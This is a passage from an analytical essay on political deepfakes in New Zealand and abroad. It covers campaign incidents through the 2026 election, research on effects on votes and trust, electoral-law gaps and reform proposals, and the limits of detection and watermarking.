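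Neither figure is a reliable total. The database includes only items its compilers consider socially or politically significant, and it has a single Australian entry even though the Australian press has reported several others. Its records go back to 2017 but collection began in 2023, so some of the growth probably reflects the start of collection rather than an increase in deepfakes. Resemble AI has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Even if both counts are very inaccurate, political deepfakes are no longer rare.

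Most political deepfakes may not be meant to deceive. Walker and colleagues (2025), whose results Roth and Gotsis summarise, classified a sample of 70 from the 2024 US presidential election. About 78% were either obviously fictional or clearly marked as AI-generated, and more of these were flattering to a politician than hostile. Barnes's comparison of the Ardern clip with a political cartoon therefore fits most of the sample, but not the remaining 22%, which could have deceived people.

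### New Zealand's experience since 2021

In May 2023 the National Party, then in opposition, acknowledged using generative AI to make pictures for attack advertisements against the Labour government. 1News' *National's rejected AI attack ads* found two of the party's pictures in the public log of Midjourney, which produces four images from each written prompt. The log also contained several dozen pictures that the party had apparently not used. One prompt read "Scared woman clutching her purse at night". Christopher Luxon, National's leader, said using AI pictures was little different from buying a stock photograph of actors.

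He had a point, because the frightened woman, the nurses and the masked robbers in the advertisements did not exist, which made the pictures synthetic media but not deepfakes. In *Deepfakes, shit-floods and the NZ election*, Manhire (2023) called the party's use of AI innocuous and worried more about what others might do with the same tools.

Scammers used deepfakes more freely. A fake video in 2024 showed Luxon, by then prime minister, promoting an online trading company, according to RNZ's *How to tell if an image or video has been created* (2025). Another used the face and voice of Sir Jim Mann, a leading endocrinologist, to target people with type 2 diabetes. These clips can do serious harm, but they are poor evidence of a political impact, because scammers want money and a trusted doctor suits their purpose as well as a prime minister does.

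The general election of 7 November 2026 was a better test. In 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026), the main parties all opposed using AI to mislead voters but disagreed about whether to use it at all. The Greens planned to use no generative AI in their campaign materials, and Labour said it made no AI images or videos. National used some and said it tried to label them. Te Pāti Māori said its MPs were "constantly the subjects of fake AI images and articles" intended to stir up anti-Māori feeling. Attack advertisements made with generative AI had started to appear by February, according to RNZ's *Are we ready for AI this election year?* (2026).

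Other material came from outside the parties. *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ's rules aren't ready* (Lensen and Geddis, 2026) described bogus news sites on Facebook that shared deepfake videos of politicians meeting at Waitangi and announcing policies. In August, *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election* (Elmas, 2026) examined a Facebook page with a Turkish name, run from Vietnam and Canada, that posted falsehoods about the Labour leader every day. It claimed that Hipkins was suing the broadcaster TVNZ for $250 million, was the subject of a Netflix series and had just had twins with his fiancée, Toni Grace. An AI-generated picture showed Grace bald in a hospital bed. The page announced Hipkins's death on 22 August and later showed him on the cover of *TIME*.

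Some of these posts attracted thousands of views. The motive is unclear, but the page seems to have been meant more to collect clicks than to swing the election. Stories about newborn twins and a Netflix series were unlikely to lose a politician votes, and the TVNZ story linked to a spam website. A fabricated Labour poster that circulated in October was more obviously political. It promised to make Ardern governor-general, as Atkinson explained in *No, Labour hasn't promised to make Jacinda Ardern NZ governor-general*. Anyone with ordinary design software could have made it.

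The New Zealand Social Media Study, an academic project that monitors campaign posts, found much less disinformation from politicians in 2026 than in 2020 or 2023, but a great many attacks, according to Mathias (2026) in *Everything we learned from a deep dive into digital advertising*. The study's early results in 2023 had already shown no fake news in any of the parliamentary parties' posts (Scoop's *Election Study Tracks Facts And Fiction In Political Parties' Social Media Campaigns*). These findings are encouraging about New Zealand's politicians, but they provide little evidence about a page run from Vietnam or the images that Te Pāti Māori complained of.

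### Whether deepfakes change votes

The international evidence on election results supports Barnes's view. Labuz and Nehring (2024) studied deepfakes from 11 countries that held elections in 2023 or had campaigns under way, and found none with a decisive impact. The Australian Electoral Commission has also said there is no evidence of AI determining a result. Roth and Gotsis report both findings, along with Labuz and Nehring's warning that the lack of a decisive impact "does not mean no effect at all".

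Ireland's 2025 presidential election was the target of a serious attempt to deceive voters. A video of fake news reports showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and stated that the election was off because another candidate had won by default. Connolly complained to the platforms and the Electoral Commission, and publicly confirmed that she was still standing. Some platforms removed the video. Connolly won the election, though the video may have lost her some votes.

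Researchers would struggle to detect a smaller effect, because voters see a huge amount of material during a campaign and often can't say what influenced them. The lack of evidence is partly a result of this difficulty. A small effect might be enough to change the result of a close contest, and Roth and Gotsis cite the argument that swaying as few as 100 voters could matter in a marginal seat. New Zealand's election was also close. With about a fifth of the votes still to be reported, the three governing parties had almost exactly half of the count, and several electorates were undecided (Manhire (2026), in *Who won the 2026 election?*). No known evidence connects a fake to any of those contests.

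Experiments give more reason for concern. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2024) found that a deepfake could damage a politician's reputation without being especially credible. Deepfakes that departed far from the politician's known positions did more damage than plausible ones. In a 2025 experiment by Viorela Dan, videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially harmed the reputations of innocent politicians, though a journalist's fact check could greatly reduce or even remove the harm. The political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave a viewer with negative feelings about them.

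These results complicate Barnes's defence of the Ardern clip. If an implausible video can still lower people's opinion of its target, calling it obviously fake doesn't show that it is harmless. But a lower opinion doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. Participants in an experiment are shown the clip, whereas a voter may scroll past it and may have made up their mind about the politician years ago.

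New campaign techniques also tend to turn out less powerful than expected. Lensen and Geddis worried that AI would let candidates tailor messages to each voter's concerns, but in a randomised experiment with 8,587 people, tailored political messages were not significantly more persuasive than a single message for everyone (University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026)). The experiment did not test deepfakes, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that a cheaper and cleverer message will win votes.

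### Trust in genuine recordings

In 2020, Gavin Ellis described to RNZ a worry about public trust that applied whoever won an election. Sarah Bickerton, a politics lecturer, developed the argument in October 2022 in Newshub's *Experts concerned over the rise of deepfake technology*. "We are a high trust society, but that can't be taken for granted," she said. She accepted that it was too late to stop people making deepfakes and wanted to limit their spread, because a viral clip could fool thousands of people at once. She cited the Christchurch Call as an example of New Zealand leading the way on a similar problem. She also expected deepfakes to follow the existing pattern of abuse against women in politics.

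Barraclough gave the opposing view in the same report, which does not quote Barnes. "That issue is already here and we've dealt with it," he said, and warned that heavy legal intervention could undermine freedom of expression. Bickerton thought doing nothing would be worse than risking some censorship, particularly with so many elections due in the next few years.

Bickerton and Barraclough were partly addressing different issues. Bickerton wanted to limit the spread of deepfakes, not their creation, and the Christchurch Call created no new offence, so her proposal did not have to be the heavy legal intervention that Barraclough feared. However, governments and companies can agree fairly easily that a video of a massacre should not spread, whereas a platform that slows down misleading political clips has to decide which clips are misleading, which makes Barraclough's concern about expression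 serious.

A British analysis of the 2024 elections in the United Kingdom and Europe, cited by Roth and Gotsis, found that fakes had confused people about which election information was authentic. In a survey of 1,010 Australians in March 2025 by the software company Adobe, 86% said AI had made it harder to tell whether digital content was real, and 77% believed that political deepfakes had increased in the previous three months. Yet Resemble AI counted only 65 political deepfake incidents worldwide in the busiest month of that year. Even allowing for many that it missed, a lot of the respondents were probably reacting to what they had heard about deepfakes rather than to ones they had seen.

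Warnings about deepfakes may themselves damage public trust in audio and video. Barnes and Barraclough saw this risk in 2019, when they asked public agencies to publicise the technology without causing "undue scepticism about audiovisual information generally". This risk is a better reason for Barnes's dislike of alarmist coverage than the one he gave the Herald, which was mainly that the predicted disasters had not happened.

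Widespread suspicion would also help a politician who had been caught on tape. Manhire imagined one dismissing a genuine recording with "Fake. Deepfake. Next." The incidents database contains only 13 genuine items falsely called deepfakes, compared with 2,201 actual deepfakes. But the compilers can record a false denial only if somebody has established that the recording is real, so the most successful denials would be missing. Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

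Ellis and Bickerton therefore make a stronger case that deepfakes reduce trust than anyone has yet made that they change votes, though it rests largely on surveys and expert impressions. The effect on trust is even harder to isolate in New Zealand. RNZ reported that only 32% of respondents to a 2025 survey trusted the news, but people have many reasons besides deepfakes to distrust it.

### What electoral law covers

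In 2019, Barnes and Barraclough listed the Electoral Act among the laws that could apply to synthetic media. Lensen and Geddis explain that the Act defines an election advertisement very broadly, as any message in any medium that directly or indirectly promotes or opposes a party or candidate. The advertisement must carry a promoter statement identifying the person responsible. Spending limits apply in the three months before election day, and anyone who promotes a candidate or party by name must first get their written permission.

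Few of the rules cover the content of advertisements. No general rule forbids false or misleading election advertisements, and nobody has to disclose the use of AI. After National's 2023 advertisements, the Electoral Commission told the NZ Herald that it had no position on AI because it did not regulate content. Karl Le Quesne, the chief electoral officer, advised voters to look for a promoter statement and not to share anything they were unsure about (Manhire). This is sensible advice, but the name and address in a promoter statement can also be forged.

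The main exception is an offence of knowingly publishing a false statement to influence votes. It applies only in the last three days of the election period, but voting now takes place over 12 days. If someone posted a video like the Irish one on the first day of voting, showing a New Zealand candidate withdrawing, people could act on it that afternoon and the offence would not apply. The ban on "undue influence" might apply, because it covers fraud that stops people from voting freely, but that ban dates from the nineteenth century and nobody has used it for many years.

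In March 2026 Lensen and Geddis proposed extending the false-statement offence to the whole voting period and requiring election advertisements to disclose any use of AI. The first proposal is very close to what the 2019 report called a nuanced amendment to existing regulation. It would apply equally to a deepfake, the Ardern poster and a plain written lie, so no court would have to decide whether a video was technically "fake". Satire would need some care, since a comedian who invents a politician's words knows that the politician never said them. Parliament could specify that the offence covers only statements a reasonable voter would take as fact.

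Disclosure is a weaker remedy because the parties most likely to obey already claim to label their AI images, while people running anonymous pages from abroad would ignore the rule. Lensen himself told RNZ in 2025 that a law requiring labels on all AI content was unworkable because bad actors could operate from another country. The 2026 proposal is more practical because it covers only election advertisements, whose promoters already have to identify themselves.

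A legal duty could also make parties more careful. In April 2025 ACT illustrated a post about mortgage savings with a stock picture of a "happy Māori couple" whose title included the words "generated ai". McKoy and Singh (2025), in *The implications of the ACT Party using AI in social media content*, report that the MP who authorised it said the party had not been completely aware that AI had produced the image. A legal duty would have given someone a reason to check the title. Isaacs (2025) called for such a duty the following month in *Playing politics with AI*.

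New South Wales went further in March 2026 and banned publishing deepfakes during an election period. Its MPs argued over whether the ban was compatible with the Australian Constitution's implied freedom of political communication, according to Roth and Gotsis. Many American states instead required disclosure on potentially deceptive advertisements and treated obvious satire more leniently (Axios).

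None of these rules would have done much about the page that targeted Hipkins. Its posts appeared more than two months before the election, its operators were overseas, and a false story about twins may not count as an election advertisement. Barnes and Barraclough's warning that new laws would face the same enforcement problems as existing ones applies here.

### Detecting and labelling fakes

In 2019 Barnes and Barraclough estimated that a skilled person with a consumer-level computer needed five to ten minutes of video, or twenty to thirty minutes of audio, to make a relatively realistic fake of the prime minister. In June 2025 Andrea Leask, deputy chief executive of Netsafe, told RNZ that "a single image or a handful of words" was enough, and that a child could do it. The old requirement had protected private citizens more than politicians, who have always appeared in hours of footage,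 but almost anyone with a social media account has posted a photograph.

Detection has not kept up with the fakes. Ben James, editor of the fact-checking service AAP FactCheck, still recommended looking for garbled writing on signs and name badges, odd shadows and skin that is too perfect, but warned that fakes had become far more sophisticated within six months. Lensen thought the general public could no longer reliably recognise AI images and that experts would soon lose the ability too.

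Lensen was also pessimistic about software that examines a file for signs of AI, which he thought would lose an arms race with the generators. Developers train many generators, such as GANs, to fool a detector, so they can use a better detector to train a better generator. Even so, a generator that has learned to beat one detector may still leave traces that another can find. Detectors also mistake human work for AI output, and Lensen opposes using them on students' work because a false accusation can do real harm. In an election, a detector that wrongly labelled a genuine recording as fake would give a dishonest politician an excuse to deny it.

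A watermark is a pattern, invisible to people, that the company running the generator builds into each picture as the software creates it. A matching tool can look for the pattern later. Elmas used OpenAI's verification tool on the pictures of Hipkins and found a watermark called SynthID in the one advertising the supposed Netflix series. The tool also identified the pictures of the twins and of Grace in hospital as AI-generated.

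A positive result of this kind is strong evidence that AI produced the picture. A negative result proves much less, because the picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark. A watermark also doesn't show whether a picture is misleading. A party's labelled cartoon could contain one, but the slowed-down recording of Nancy Pelosi would not, because it was made without a generator. Elmas still had to check the page's stories by looking for credible reports that Hipkins had sued TVNZ or appeared in a documentary, and there were none.

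In 2019, Barnes and Barraclough recommended that anyone who made or shared highly realistic synthetic media consider stating how far software had altered it and how much of it a camera or microphone had captured. This would have told viewers more than a simple "made with AI" label, because it would distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented scene. It depends on makers being honest, so it would help with National's advertisements but not with the fake hospital pictures.

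For dishonest ones, the pair looked to digital forensics. They wanted public agencies to consider whether private organisations could use forensic services too, so that people could settle disputes about a recording before anyone made a formal complaint. They also suggested that New Zealand, with its strong visual effects industry, might sell this expertise abroad. The Hipkins case shows how useful quick access can be, since the fact check appeared four days after the page announced his death, whereas the one on the Ardern clip had taken about a year. In the Hipkins case the expertise came from abroad, from fact-checkers at an Australian news agency who used an American company's tool.
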